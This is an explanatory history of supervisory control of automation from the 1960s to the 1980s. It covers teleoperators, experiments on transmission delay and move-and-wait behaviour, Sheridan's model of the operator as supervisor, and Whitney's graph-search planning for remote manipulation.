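# Supervisory control: the human operator as supervisor of automation, 1960s to 1980s

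## What supervisory control is, and the manual control it replaced

In supervisory control, a person intermittently sets goals for, monitors and corrects a computer, which steers the machine from moment to moment. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed the idea with his students in the 1960s for mechanical arms on the Moon and under the sea. By the 1980s engineers and psychologists were using it to describe the work of airline pilots, power-station operators and people who tend factory robots. It replaced an older model of the operator's work, manual control, in which the person steers the machine continuously and reacts to its response.

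### The operator inside the loop

A pilot who wants to fly due east, a heading of 90 degrees, sees that her compass reads 84. She banks the aircraft to turn it, then gradually levels the wings as the compass nears 90. The compass shows her the effect of her commands. Engineers call this information feedback, and they call the whole circuit, from compass to eye to hand to aircraft and back to compass, a closed loop. A driver keeping a car in its lane closes a similar loop by watching the road. If the driver shut her eyes and turned the wheel by an amount that had worked before, she would be acting open loop, without feedback to correct the movement while it was under way.

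A simple model of the pilot fits on one line. Let *e* be the heading error in degrees, and suppose that the pilot applies *K* degrees of bank for each degree of error. The aircraft turns at *c* degrees per second for each degree of bank, so the error shrinks at a rate of *cKe*. At 100 metres per second *c* is roughly 0.1. A pilot with *K* = 2 therefore meets the six-degree error with 12 degrees of bank, and after five seconds about 2.2 degrees remain. That ignores her reaction time. If she responds to the error as it stood τ seconds ago, the equation becomes:

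d*e*/d*t* = −*cK* · *e*(*t* − τ)

A larger *K* removes the error faster, but only up to a point. Once *cK*τ exceeds π/2 (about 1.57), the corrections arrive so late that they add to the error, and the aircraft swings farther and farther from side to side. A longer τ therefore forces the pilot to make gentler corrections, which remove the error more slowly.

Real models of operators were more elaborate versions of this. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, a history of 1940 to 1985, traces them to wartime work on tanks and aircraft. In 1944, Arnold Tustin in Britain published a model that described the human operator with the same kind of equations engineers used for machines. By the 1960s the best of these models could predict a person's response with 95% accuracy, at least in well-defined tracking tasks. Sheridan singles out a 1965 finding by Duane McRuer and his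 colleagues that people adapt to whatever they are controlling, so that the person and the machine together behave in much the same way even when the machine changes. In the terms above, a pilot who moves to an aircraft with twice the *c* will learn to use half the *K*, and *cK* stays the same. Researchers therefore needed to model the person and the machine together.

This was a scientific success, and it also shows the drawback of manual control, in which the control loop runs through the person. If a pilot flying by hand looks away for ten seconds, nobody corrects the aircraft during that time. Supervisory control begins when an autopilot makes those corrections instead.

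### Goertz's manipulators

In some of the purest manual control of the period, operators worked through a wall. Nuclear laboratories needed people to handle radioactive material without going near it. In the late 1940s and the 1950s, Raymond Goertz, an engineer at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, built teleoperators for the job, which are machines that let a person sense and act at a distance.

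Goertz, in *Human Factors in Design of Remote-Handling Equipment*, explained that a general-purpose arm needs six independent motions, because an object can move in three directions and rotate about three axes, plus a seventh to grip. Argonne's electric arm of the late 1940s gave the operator a separate switch for each motion. It could carry loads, but people worked it slowly and by trial and error, partly because of how the controls were laid out. If the operator swung the tongs round to face the opposite way, the twist switch turned them in the reverse direction.

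Goertz gave the operator a pair of matching arms. The operator moved one on the safe side of the wall, and the other made the same movements on the far side. He called the arrangement "master-slave", a name that remained in use for decades. The link worked in both directions, so a push on the far arm also pushed back on the operator's hand. Goertz thought this essential because, in his words, manipulation is "a series of collisions with motions and forces mixed in". An arm that does not yield on contact hits things with too much force, and he worried that it could punch holes in the skin of a spacecraft.

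Goertz reported that the Aerospace Medical Laboratory had timed his Model 8 arm against bare hands and found that the arm took six to ten times as long, perhaps eight on average. He thought this made the arm look better than it was, because the testers had picked only jobs it could do. He estimated that a master-slave arm such as the Model 8 was about ten times as fast as a switch-operated one. By these two ratios, a job that takes a hand ten seconds would take the Model 8 over a minute and the switch-operated arm more than thirteen minutes. The ratios come from different sets of tasks, so this is only a rough guide to how much the natural movement and felt forces helped the operator.

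The early master-slave arms used cables and linkages, which kept the operator just outside the wall. Goertz moved on to electrical versions, in which motors at each end reproduced the forces at the other. With closed-circuit television added, the operator could work from much further away. According to Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, the US Navy was soon attaching such arms to submarines, and offshore oil and cable-laying firms used them in place of divers. In 1959, Hughes Aircraft built a mobile machine called the Mobot for Sandia Laboratory, which needed to handle radioactive materials. Sandia's press release billed it as a "Replacement for Man", according to IEEE Spectrum's *The 1961 Mobot Mark II Had All the Moves*, though the Mobot had no autonomy and a person directed it throughout.

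Remote control moved the operator away from the machine, but a person still made every correction by eye and hand. That works only when feedback arrives quickly. Feedback from a remote-controlled arm on the Moon arrives seconds late, and experiments at MIT in the early 1960s showed that such delays slowed operators badly.

### What a supervisor does

Sheridan's solution was to put a computer at the far end and let it close the fast loop there. The person would deal with the computer roughly as a manager deals with staff. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explain the comparison in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a 1983 workshop of nine specialists in Florida. A supervisor gives general directives, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and summarize the detailed results for the supervisor. The more intelligent the subordinates, the less the supervisor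 has to be involved in the process.

They divide the human's role into five steps: planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. One small job can involve all five. Suppose a remote robot arm has to pick up a block and put it into a slightly larger hole. The arm has a camera, a gripper and a force sensor, and a computer beside it can read the sensor and drive the motors. The operator watches on a screen elsewhere. Under manual control she would guide the block down by eye, see it catch on the rim, back off, shift it a little and try again, perhaps a dozen times.

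As a supervisor, she plans first. She breaks the task into subgoals that the machine can reach by itself: the gripper around the block, the block above the hole, and the block seated. She also decides what the computer should treat as trouble and which parts of the job she would rather do herself.

Then she instructs, or teaches, the computer. Sheridan says these instructions typically take the form of rules: if the sensors register a certain pattern, do this, otherwise do that. Here the rules might have the computer lower the block until the force sensor registers contact. If the gripper is then low enough for the block to be inside the hole, it would let go. If the gripper is still too high, the block is sitting on the rim, so the computer would lift it, move it two millimetres and lower it again, stopping after six failures.

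The computer now carries this out while she monitors, watching the picture and the readings for departures from what she intended. Monitoring also includes small adjustments that do not interrupt the work, such as lowering the contact force if the block looks fragile.

Suppose the sixth attempt fails and the arm stops. The operator sees in the picture that the block has tilted in the gripper, which her rule did not allow for. She intervenes in the automatic loop. She might straighten the block herself with a joystick, returning to manual control for half a minute, or write a new instruction and let the computer continue. Moving from monitoring to direct control is called a takeover.

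Last, she learns that the block tilted because the gripper held it near one end, so she starts her next plan with a grip at the middle.

In the workshop's diagram, these steps form three loops that run at different speeds. The quickest is within monitoring, where the operator watches and makes small adjustments. A slower loop runs from intervening back to instructing, and the slowest runs from learning back to planning. In the example, the loops might take seconds, minutes and the interval until the next block, respectively.

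Sheridan gave more than one version of the list. His report for the Office of Naval Research, *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984), lists six functions because he counts discovering that the computer has failed or finished separately from monitoring. A short later text by Sheridan, *Automation*, also lists six, with "programming" in place of teaching and "diagnosing" as the additional item. The extra step is useful because, in the example, noticing that the arm has stopped is easy, but working out that the block has tilted takes a good picture and some thought. The operator also has to discover success, since a block lying across the hole can look much like a block inside it.

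Sheridan points out that the comparison with human staff is limited because a remote robot usually begins with little or no context. A human assistant in the room already knows which object is the block and where the hole is. Someone has to specify both for the computer, which reduces the effort the supervisor saves by not steering.

### Between the joystick and the robot

Supervisory control lies between direct manual control and a fully automatic robot. In *Telerobotics*, Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues describe a spectrum of control. Under direct control, the user determines all the motion of the remote machine, as with Goertz's arms. Under shared control, the user steers with some automatic help, such as adjustments to the motion based on the machine's own sensors. Under supervisory control, the user gives commands and receives feedback at a higher level, and the machine handles the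 details. Their example is the Mars rovers, where signals take minutes to arrive, so a person sets the goal of a movement and the rover uses its own sensors to reach it. A fully automatic robot falls outside the spectrum because it runs its program without human input.

Sheridan noticed that industrial robots were gradually crossing that last boundary. They were economical for spot welding and paint spraying, where a factory repeats the same job for a fairly long time. For short runs, teaching the robot each new task became a large part of the cost, and someone often had to stand by in case it went wrong. A person who keeps reprogramming a robot and stands by to intervene is a supervisor. Sheridan says the supervised machine need not be remote.

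Sheridan and Hennessy define supervisory control in a strict sense and a broad one. In the strict sense, the computer closes a loop through its own sensors and motors, as the arm does when it lowers the block until it senses contact. In the broad sense, the computer need only turn a simple command into detailed movements, without checking the result, or condense many readings into one display. The operator may be unable to tell which is happening, since she sees and acts only through the computer. The strict sense is more useful because almost any machine with a computer in it would qualify under the broad one. Their simplest example of the strict sense is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to override the automatic closing.

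The workshop justified keeping a person in the system on the grounds that people were still far better than any automatic controller at finding the best course in non-routine circumstances, partly because nobody could write equations for the goals and the system's behaviour in situations that nobody had foreseen. This argument rested on the state of the art in 1984 and weakens as computers improve, as Sheridan recognized. He wrote that artificial intelligence researchers were already starting to work on planning, and that perhaps the only role left to the human would eventually be to decide what is good and what is not.

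### Sheridan, and how the idea spread

Sheridan came to the field as a young US Air Force officer at the service's aeromedical laboratory in Ohio, where, he recalls in the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Fellow Profile*, he was a test subject in centrifuge runs, ejection-seat rides and parachute jumps. He had trained as a mechanical engineer at Purdue. He took a master's degree at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1954 and a doctorate at MIT in 1959, and also took psychology courses at Harvard. His thesis dealt with the human operator as a control element, a model he later helped to displace. He stayed at MIT, where he directed the Human-Machine Systems Laboratory and was professor of engineering and applied psychology. MIT News, in *Sheridan appointed to Ford Professorship*, calls his 1974 textbook *Man-Machine Systems*, written with William Ferrell, his collaborator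 in the early experiments, a seminal contribution.

Supervisory control spread from manipulators to other fields. In the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Sheridan (1967) and Ferrell proposed a computer-controlled unit on the Moon that could make limited decisions under supervision from Earth. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of manipulation*, made the same case at a NASA conference on manual control. Supervision helped even without a signal delay, because a computer at the arm could react faster than a distant person when a grasped object began to slip. By the end of the 1970s researchers at MIT had turned to undersea work, for which Brooks and Sheridan described a supervisory system in *Superman*. Aircraft and power plants had acquired automatic controllers independently, and the supervisor's functions fitted what their crews now did. The 1984 workshop report lists aircraft,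 spacecraft, ships, undersea vehicles, oil and chemical plants, power generation and factory robots as fields for supervisory control. The workshop's members thought that engineers knew how to design displays and manual control loops but were "neophytes" at designing for a supervisor, even though industry and government were already installing the new systems.

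## Remote manipulation with a time delay, 1961 to 1966

A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so an operator on Earth who moves a mechanical arm there sees it move about 2.6 seconds later. The transmission delay is the time the communication link adds between a command and the sight of its result. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, gave 2.6 seconds as the average for the Moon and 188 seconds as the minimum for Mars. When Mars is on the far side of the Sun, about 400 million kilometres away, the delay is nearer 45 minutes.

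In the equation for the pilot's heading error, the error dies away only while *cK*τ stays below about 1.57. With a reaction time τ of 0.2 seconds, the rate of correction *cK* can be as high as 7.9 per second. Adding the Moon's 2.6-second delay lowers that limit to 0.56, and adding 188 seconds for Mars lowers it to 0.008. Someone continuously steering a machine on Mars would have to remove less than one per cent of the error each second, and in practice even less, because at the limit the swings never die out.

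### Driving on the Moon from Earth

In 1961, James Adams, an engineer at Stanford University, measured how a time delay affected operators. NASA was planning to put a remotely driven vehicle on the Moon, and Adams (1961) reported in *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag* that he had found little useful published data on how a delay would affect the driver.

Because the signal is delayed in both directions, the driver sees the vehicle as it was 1.3 seconds ago, and a turn of the wheel will reach it 1.3 seconds from now. To steer correctly, she has to work out where the vehicle will be by then. She can do that only by remembering the commands she has sent over the past 2.6 seconds and adding up their effects. Adams called this "mental gymnastics" and expected it to get harder as the vehicle went faster or the ground got rougher.

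Adams reduced the task to two lines on an oscilloscope screen. One line represented the road and wandered from side to side in a pattern made of four sine waves. The operator turned a knob to move the other line, which represented the vehicle. Adams recorded the vehicle's movements on a loop of magnetic tape and played them back to the screen up to six seconds later. At full speed the test was very roughly equivalent to driving at 16 kilometres an hour between obstacles nine metres apart. He also ran it at a half, a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth of that speed. He used only two operators, both engineering graduate students, so that each could do many runs.

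In one version, Adams told the operator to steer along the road as it looked at that moment. He scored the vehicle's true position, although the screen showed only where it had been. This was like giving the driver a view of the road ahead, since he knew where the vehicle ought to be when his command took effect. In another version, the operator had to keep the delayed line on the road with no warning of the next bend, as if he were driving through a maze of tall rocks. Adams expected a real lunar driver to do better than this but worse than the operator with the view ahead. He also ran a version with the view ahead in which the knob set the vehicle's sideways acceleration instead of its sideways speed, which is closer to how a car steers.

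The table gives the fastest speed at which an operator stayed on target at least half the time, as a share of full speed.

| Version | No delay | Delay of 2.5 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| View of the road ahead | Full | Just under 1/4 |
| No view ahead | Full | 1/8 |
| View ahead, car-like steering | 1/2 | 1/8 |

By Adams's rough conversion, a driver who could manage 16 kilometres an hour without a delay would have to slow to between 2 and 4 with one. The delay cut speed by slightly more when he required operators to be on target 80% of the time instead of half the time. He warned readers not to treat these results as data for a real Moon vehicle. Being on target half the time is hardly a safe standard for driving, and he noted that a single surge of error could wreck a vehicle on a run that otherwise scored well. He planned to drive a small vehicle by television next and expected a similar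 loss of speed.

At half speed with a three-second delay, one operator's line ended up almost 180 degrees out of phase with the road, so it swung left as the road swung right. At quarter speed with a six-second delay, an operator stopped trying to follow the curve. He waited until he had some idea of where the road was going, made a large movement, and waited again, so his track became a series of steps that matched the road only at its extremes.

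### Moving and waiting

That tactic works poorly for driving, because the road keeps changing during the wait, but much better for handling a block, which stays where it is.

Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, tested a simple remote hand that moved in two directions and could close on a small block. They used delays of 0, 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds. The operators could see the remote hand clearly, but not the control they were holding. Ferrell then wrote his doctoral thesis at MIT on the subject, *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1964), with Sheridan as his adviser. In an article of the same title, Ferrell (1965) reported that most operators had adopted a move-and-wait strategy without prompting. They made one open-loop move, stopped, waited for the delayed picture to catch up, and then made the next.

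Suppose the block is 16 centimetres away and the delay is 3.2 seconds. The operator moves her control by what she judges to be 16 centimetres, then holds still for 3.2 seconds until the picture shows where the hand has stopped. It is four centimetres short, so she moves it four centimetres and waits again. Because nothing moves while she waits, the delayed picture is accurate when she acts on it. She never reacts to an error that no longer exists, so the growing swings of continuous control do not occur.

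This made the time a task would take predictable. In its simplest form, the prediction is:

*t*(*I*) = *t*₀(*I*) + *N*(*I*) · (*r* + *d*)

Here *t* is the time with the delay, *t*₀ is the time the same task takes without one, *N* is the number of waits, *r* is a reaction time of about 0.2 seconds and *d* is the delay. Both *t*₀ and *N* depend on *I*, the difficulty of the task. For a task that takes two seconds without a delay and needs four waits, the predicted time at the 1963 experiment's longest delay, 3.2 seconds, is 2 + 4 × (0.2 + 3.2), or 15.6 seconds. With a one-second delay it is 6.8 seconds, and with the Moon's delay of 2.6 seconds it is 13.2 seconds. With Mars's delay of 188 seconds it is more than twelve and a half minutes.

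The experimenters could make these predictions from measurements that did not depend on the delay. This suggests that people made roughly the same blind moves they would have made without a delay, and waited after each one.

The index of difficulty is the logarithm of the ratio of the distance to be moved to the error the task allows. With logarithms to base 2, moving 16 centimetres to within one centimetre scores 4, and moving 16 centimetres to within half a centimetre scores 5. Ferrell found that the number of waits rose linearly with this index. A logarithmic relationship is to be expected if each blind move removes about the same fraction of the remaining distance. If a move typically leaves a quarter of the distance uncovered, the first reduces it from 16 centimetres to four, the second to one and the third to a quarter of a centimetre. Greater precision therefore requires more waits,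 but doubling the precision does not double their number.

These results came from a very simple hand. A general-purpose arm needs the six motions that Goertz listed, and operators might have coped less well with the delay when they had that many to control. James Black, a student of Sheridan's, tested this at the end of the decade in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970). He used one of Argonne's electric master-slave arms with its force feedback switched off. He delayed the picture by threading a single videotape through two recorders, so that the second played each image 3.5 seconds after the first recorded it. He also played white noise into the operators' earphones so that they could not tell what the arm was doing from the sound of its motors.

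Three students with no experience of remote manipulators each practised for four and a half hours. They then completed 360 trials in all, stacking blocks, moving a peg from one hole to another and fitting a plate with a hole in it over a peg. All three adopted move-and-wait, though Black had not told them about it. The tasks took about ten times as long with the delay as without it. Black called the factor of ten a coincidence, and by the formula it should change with the length of the delay. He confirmed that the time rose in a straight line with the number of waits, and that each wait added slightly more time than the delay itself, as it should if the operator also needs a moment to react. The sample was small, but the results agree with those from other operators using a much simpler device, which is good evidence that the rule is general, at least for tasks in which nothing moves by itself.

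Black timed the parts of each task separately. With the delay, carrying an object across the table took a smaller share of the total time and the final positioning took a larger share, because positioning needs many small moves, each with its own wait. With the plate, he tried holes with 13 and 3 millimetres of clearance. The tighter hole made positioning significantly slower with the delay but made no clear difference without it.

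He also found difficulties that the formula does not account for. Operators had to hold the control still during each wait, and even breathing could move it enough to spoil an accurate alignment. Television gave them poor depth perception. Without the delay, they compensated by jiggling the object back and forth around the target until it looked right, but they could not do that when each jiggle took 3.5 seconds to appear.

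In *Effects of Onset Latency and Robot Speed Delays on Mimicry-Control Teleoperation*, Rakita, Mutlu and Gleicher (2020) had people control a robot arm by moving their own arms, with delays of 250, 500 and 750 milliseconds. Participants quickly learned to work with a robot that moved slowly, but they found no strategy for overcoming a substantial delay before it started moving. Two of the three tasks, stirring in a cake pan and tracing handwriting, involved continuous movement, which may have made stopping to wait less natural. Very short delays may also be hard to recognize as delays. One of Adams's operators scored little better with a quarter-second delay than with half a second, and Adams thought the shorter delay felt like a sluggish control, for which the operator overcompensated.

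### Forces that arrive late

Goertz had considered force feedback essential to good manipulation. Sheridan credits Ferrell with showing in 1966 that, with a transmission delay, force feedback can make the system unstable when it goes continuously to the hand that works the control.

Suppose the operator lowers a remote arm onto a rock on the Moon. The arm touches the rock, but she keeps pressing because she feels nothing yet. When the force finally reaches the handle, it pushes her hand upwards. Because the handle also commands the arm, the arm lifts off the rock. The force then vanishes, and after another delay the handle goes slack, her hand drops and the arm strikes the rock again. This happens because the delayed force moves her hand before she has decided anything. A delayed picture would not cause it, because she could hold still until the picture caught up.

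Switching the forces off, as Black did, avoids the instability but leaves the operator unable to feel what the arm is touching. His students sometimes pressed the jaws so hard against the table that the arm could not move sideways, and it could take them several rounds of moving and waiting to notice. As a compromise, Sheridan suggested that the handle could push briefly when the arm met a sudden or large force, provided that the system did not pass the operator's hand movements on to the arm during the push.

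Engineers have since found other ways around the problem. Sheridan (1993) reviewed thirty years of research in *Space teleoperation through time delay* and recommended having a computer at the far end make the arm yield when it touches something. In a later experiment, described in Robohub's *How do we control robots on the moon*, an astronaut on the International Space Station felt a robot on Earth touch the ground and pick up rock samples. The delay could reach a second, which might have made ordinary force feedback unstable, so the engineers developed a special control method.

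### Fewer commands, and the space missions

By the mid-1960s the MIT experiments had shown that remote manipulation was possible despite a delay. Ferrell and Sheridan wrote that people using move-and-wait could work with high accuracy and reliability. The time they took increased with the number of waits multiplied by the delay. Engineers cannot shorten the delay, because radio signals already travel at the speed of light, so they have to reduce the number of waits.

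Operators can reduce the number of waits by making each command cover more of the task. With a delay of 188 seconds, an operator who needs a dozen tries to get the block past the rim of its hole by hand spends nearly 38 minutes waiting. If a computer beside the arm makes the corrections, she sends one command and waits once, for a little over three minutes. McCandlish (1966), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, began testing this kind of help on a simulated arm. A later method reduced the number of waits by drawing a computer's prediction of the arm's present position over the delayed picture.

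A longer command also carries a risk that short moves avoid. If it goes wrong halfway, the machine may carry on during the delay before the operator finds out. Commands can therefore be made longer only as far as the remote machine can be relied on to finish them or stop.

Operators of Surveyor, NASA's series of unmanned lunar landers, faced the delay in practice soon after these experiments. Surveyor 3 landed in April 1967 with a small scoop on an arm, and operators on Earth dug with it by sending short commands and checking television pictures between them. Sheridan wrote that Surveyor had demonstrated the problem "vividly". The Soviet Union later drove vehicles on the Moon from Earth, Lunokhod 1 from November 1970 and Lunokhod 2 from January 1973. Their crews steered using a series of still television pictures, at no more than about two kilometres an hour. That is close to the lower speed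 implied by Adams's tests, although rough ground and infrequent pictures also slowed the drivers.

Sheridan noted in his 1993 review that most later space programmes avoided the delay by not operating machines from the ground. He thought the United States might have got further, and more cheaply, if it had committed itself to operating them that way.

Avoiding the delay on Mars would mean sending people there. The alternative is to send longer commands. Rover teams usually transmit instructions for a whole Martian day's work at once and read the results afterwards, partly because a rover can exchange data with Earth only at certain times of day. The wait is therefore often many hours longer than the radio delay.

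## The 1967 design: a human supervisor, a local computer and a remote computer

An operator's command can cover more of a task only if a machine at the far end can finish that part without her. In their 1967 article, Ferrell and Sheridan proposed dividing the work among a person, a computer beside her and a second computer beside the arm. They also considered an independent robot that would handle every contingency itself, with people reprogramming it only occasionally. Both designs need some intelligence at the far end, but the supervised machine needs less because a person can help when it gets stuck.

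They also had reasons besides delay for wanting this. An operator might have a disability or other jobs to attend to, and noise or a shortage of power might degrade the signals. In any of these cases she would do badly if she had to steer the arm continuously.

### Three loops

Suppose the block and the hole are on the Moon and the operator is on Earth. Ferrell and Sheridan drew the system as three loops.

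The remote loop runs from the arm's sensors through the remote computer to the motors. It works toward a short-range goal, such as lowering the block until it touches something, and can react in a fraction of a second because no signal leaves the Moon.

The supervisory loop includes the person, who sets a goal every so often, adjusts the remote machine's settings and, if necessary, moves the arm directly. Each cycle takes at least 2.6 seconds.

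The local loop runs entirely on Earth. The operator's own computer holds a model of the arm and its surroundings, so she can try a command on the model and see at once what the arm would probably do. Ferrell and Sheridan called this "quasi-feedback". Its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the model. If the block has slipped since the last picture arrived, the model will show a successful grasp, and she will discover the mistake only when the real picture comes back.

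In the 1967 design, the local computer also translated between displays and controls that suit a person and compact signals that suit a radio link. Doing this on Earth saved capacity in the remote computer, where capacity was more expensive.

The remote computer needs its own model of the world to choose its moves. Ferrell and Sheridan took this point from H. A. Ernst, who had built a computer-controlled hand at MIT in 1961 that found blocks by touch and stacked them. The size of the model depends on how many things can vary and how finely the computer divides each one. Good sensors can make up for a coarse model. For example, to touch an object gently, an arm needs either the object's exact position or a sense of touch.

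### Manipulation as a route through a graph

When a supervisor asks for the block to be put in the hole, a computer has to work out the movements in between. Whitney (1968) developed a way to do this in *State Space Models of Remote Manipulation Tasks*, a doctoral thesis that Sheridan supervised. Other engineers had used control theory to steer the arm, but Whitney applied it to the whole work site, including the objects, so that the operator could specify the arrangement she wanted and leave the movements to the computer.

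One of his examples has five positions in a row, with a block at position 2. The jaws start closed at position 4, and the operator wants them closed at position 1 without disturbing the block. The machine has four commands: open, close, move one place left and move one place right. Open jaws can straddle the block as they pass, but closed jaws would hit it.

Each combination of jaw position and jaw setting is a state, so there are ten states. Whitney drew them as points and joined two points with a line wherever a single command leads from one to the other. He left out the lines for closed jaws moving between positions 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3, because the block is in the way. Any route through the resulting graph from the present state to the desired one is a way to do the job.

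Many routes would work, including ones that wander back and forth, so he gave each line a cost. Opening or closing the jaws costs 1, and moving them costs 2 when they are closed and 3 when they are open. He admitted that the 3 was partly an aesthetic choice, because he did not want the jaws moving wide open for no reason. The costs could equally represent fuel, time or risk. They let the operator influence how the machine does the work without specifying each step. If pushing an object might damage it, for example, she can give pushing a high cost, and the computer will carry the object instead wherever it can.

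To find the cheapest route, Whitney used a method that L. R. Ford had described at the RAND Corporation in 1956. The computer gives the starting state a cost of 0 and every other state a cost of infinity. It then takes each state *s* in turn and looks at its neighbours *n*:

*C*(*s*) = the smallest value of *C*(*n*) + cost of the step from *n* to *s*

It repeats this for all the states until a full pass changes nothing. The table shows the method applied to the ten states, with the closed ones taken from left to right and then the open ones.

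| State of the jaws | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed at 1 (goal) | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 10 |
| Closed at 2 (gripping the block) | ∞ | ∞ | 7 | 7 |
| Closed at 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Closed at 4 (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Closed at 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Open at 1 | ∞ | ∞ | 9 | 9 |
| Open at 2 | ∞ | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Open at 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Open at 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
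| Open at 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In the first pass, the computer reaches "closed at 3" from the start for 2, and then "open at 3" for 1 more. It has already passed over "open at 2" by then, so it doesn't reach that state until the second pass. A fifth pass would change nothing, so the search stops.

The lowest cost of reaching the goal is 10. Tracing that path backwards gives the commands: left, open, left, left, close. Opening the jaws first and then moving three places left would also work, but at a cost of 11. At two binary digits per command, the plan takes ten digits, which a radio link can easily send to the remote computer.

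The order in which the computer takes the states affects the speed but not the answer. If it takes the open states first and works from right to left, the first pass finds the route costing 11, the second corrects it to 10, and later passes change nothing. Whitney's program switched between two opposite orders whenever one stopped making much progress. On a maze with 15 positions each way, that cut the average from 27 passes to 8, or from 2.7 seconds to 0.8 on a PDP-8, a small computer of the time.

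### What the operator's subgoal saves

The ten-state graph cannot represent carrying the block, because the block's position is not part of the state. Including it gives five positions for the jaws, five for the block and two jaw settings, or 50 states. Each additional object multiplies the number of states again.

Ferrell and Sheridan illustrated the problem with two blocks on a flat surface. The operator wants to move block A, but block B and a wall are in the way. If each object can be at any of ten positions in each direction, each block has 100 possible positions, and the jaws have 200 states because they can also be open or closed. A graph of the whole task has 200 × 100 × 100 states, or 2 million.

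If the operator divides the task into moving B out of the way and then moving A, the computer can treat A as a fixed obstacle during the first step and B as one during the second. Each step needs a graph of only 200 × 100, or 20,000 states, a hundredth of the original number. The computer can discard the first graph before it builds the second, and even for both steps together it has to examine only a fiftieth as many states as before.

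A person does this with almost no effort, because she can see that B has to move first. Without her help, the computer would also examine every plan that moves B somewhere useless. However, the search through 2 million states would find the most efficient plan for the whole task, including the best place to put B, while the divided search is limited to the place the operator names. If she chooses badly, the overall plan will be inefficient even if the machine carries out each part efficiently.

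Whitney found a compromise in which the operator names several acceptable places and the computer picks the best of them. He worked out an example with a doorway that two objects might be blocking, on a surface with only 36 positions. The operator marks the objects that might need to move and the places where they could go, and the computer chooses which to move, in what order and to where. He estimated that a PDP-8 would need 147 seconds for this, against about 4,800 days, or thirteen years, for the complete search. The comparison favored the complete search, because he assumed that it would finish in a tenth of the maximum number of passes and that the smaller searches would need the maximum. He did not run either version.

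Whitney did build a machine that used the simpler parts of the method. It was a converted plotting table with motor-driven jaws that could move square objects around an area 15 inches on a side. Its computer, a PDP-8, had only 4,096 words of memory, too few even for the 20,000 states of half the two-block task, so he reduced the graph to the jaws' position and kept the objects in a separate list. An operator could type the name of an object and then the place to put it. When the jaws hit something unexpected, they backed up, and the computer typed the obstacle's estimated position so that the operator could name it. The computer then found another route from the jaws' position.

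Whitney introduced no transmission delay, reasoning that the operator took no part in the detailed movements and so the delay "could as well be an hour as a second". That holds only while the plan works or the computer can recover by itself. If the jaws knocked an object off the grid, the computer had no state to represent what had happened, and the operator had no command to correct it. Whitney compared her to a pianist trying to play the notes in the cracks between the keys. His solution was to let her move the jaws directly, but the length of the delay matters a great deal under direct control.

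### How much to leave to the machine

Ferrell and Sheridan sketched a graph of the time a complex task would take against the percentage of decisions the machine makes, with separate curves for different delays. If the person makes all the decisions, she has to move and wait, and handing some of them to the machine means fewer waits. If the machine makes all of them, the time becomes large and impossible to specify, because the machine would need its supervisor's goals and abilities to handle whatever came up. The magazine's caption puts the shortest time at this end, which contradicts the article's text.

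The fastest arrangement therefore lies somewhere between full human control and full machine control, and it moves closer to the machine's end as the delay grows. With a short delay, direct control is quickest. Suppose a job takes one minute by hand without a delay and needs 20 waits, each lasting the delay plus a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. Supervision cuts the waits to five but adds a minute for giving instructions and for slower, more careful movements. With the Moon's delay, the job takes 116 seconds by hand and 134 under supervision. With a delay of 188 seconds, it takes 64 minutes by hand and less than 18 under supervision.

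The sketch contains no data and leaves out how far ahead a person is willing to commit. Whitney thought that operators would not tolerate commands covering more than about ten pick-and-place operations, since one mishap early in the sequence could spoil the rest. He was speculating too, but his guess implies that people might give shorter commands than the quickest arrangement would require.

### McCandlish's experiment

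McCandlish had already tested a simple form of supervision for his master's thesis. He programmed MIT's PDP-1 computer to draw a pair of jaws, a block and a hole on a screen and update the picture 15 times a second. Operators set the speed of the jaws with two knobs, one for each direction, and opened and closed the jaws with switches. The block could bounce, topple or break, and a run failed if the operator crushed it or drove it into the ground.

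He then made the task harder to stop his subjects getting bored. The hole was only 0.07 inches (1.8 millimetres) wider than the block, and the loaded jaws took 8.5 seconds to complete about two-thirds of any change in speed. With a delay of 12.8 seconds, the task was difficult enough that visitors applauded one student for completing a run.

McCandlish wrote three automatic subroutines for the parts of the task that needed precision. The first closed the jaws on the block and lifted it. The second searched for the hole by lowering the block to the ground, noting the height, and trying again in steps until the block sank lower than before. The third lowered the block to the bottom and released it. Operators started each subroutine with a switch and could stop it at any time. They still had to bring the jaws to the block and carry it most of the way to the hole.

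Two engineering graduate students did the supervised runs, both with no delay and with a 12.8-second delay. D.B. had taken part in the earlier experiments, while K.C. had started with less than ten hours' training. McCandlish told them to use as few commands as possible. Each change of a knob or switch counted as a command. He timed them but told them not to hurry.

In preliminary trials, the subroutines helped little. The students thought they now only had to press switches, but they still had to judge distances and speeds. Ferrell and Sheridan noted that the students did worse on the part of the task that was not automated, and used the subroutines to make the job easier instead of improving their score. The table shows the averages from the main runs.

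| Delay and method | D.B.: seconds | D.B.: commands | K.C.: seconds | K.C.: commands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, by hand | 90 | 20.0 | 91 | 22.0 |
| None, three subroutines | 140 | 18.7 | 129 | 17.1 |
| 12.8 seconds, by hand | 260 | 32.2 | 230 | 24.2 |
| 12.8 seconds, by hand, repeated later | 210 | 30.3 | not repeated | not repeated |
| 12.8 seconds, three subroutines | 207 | 20.5 | 286 | 16.4 |

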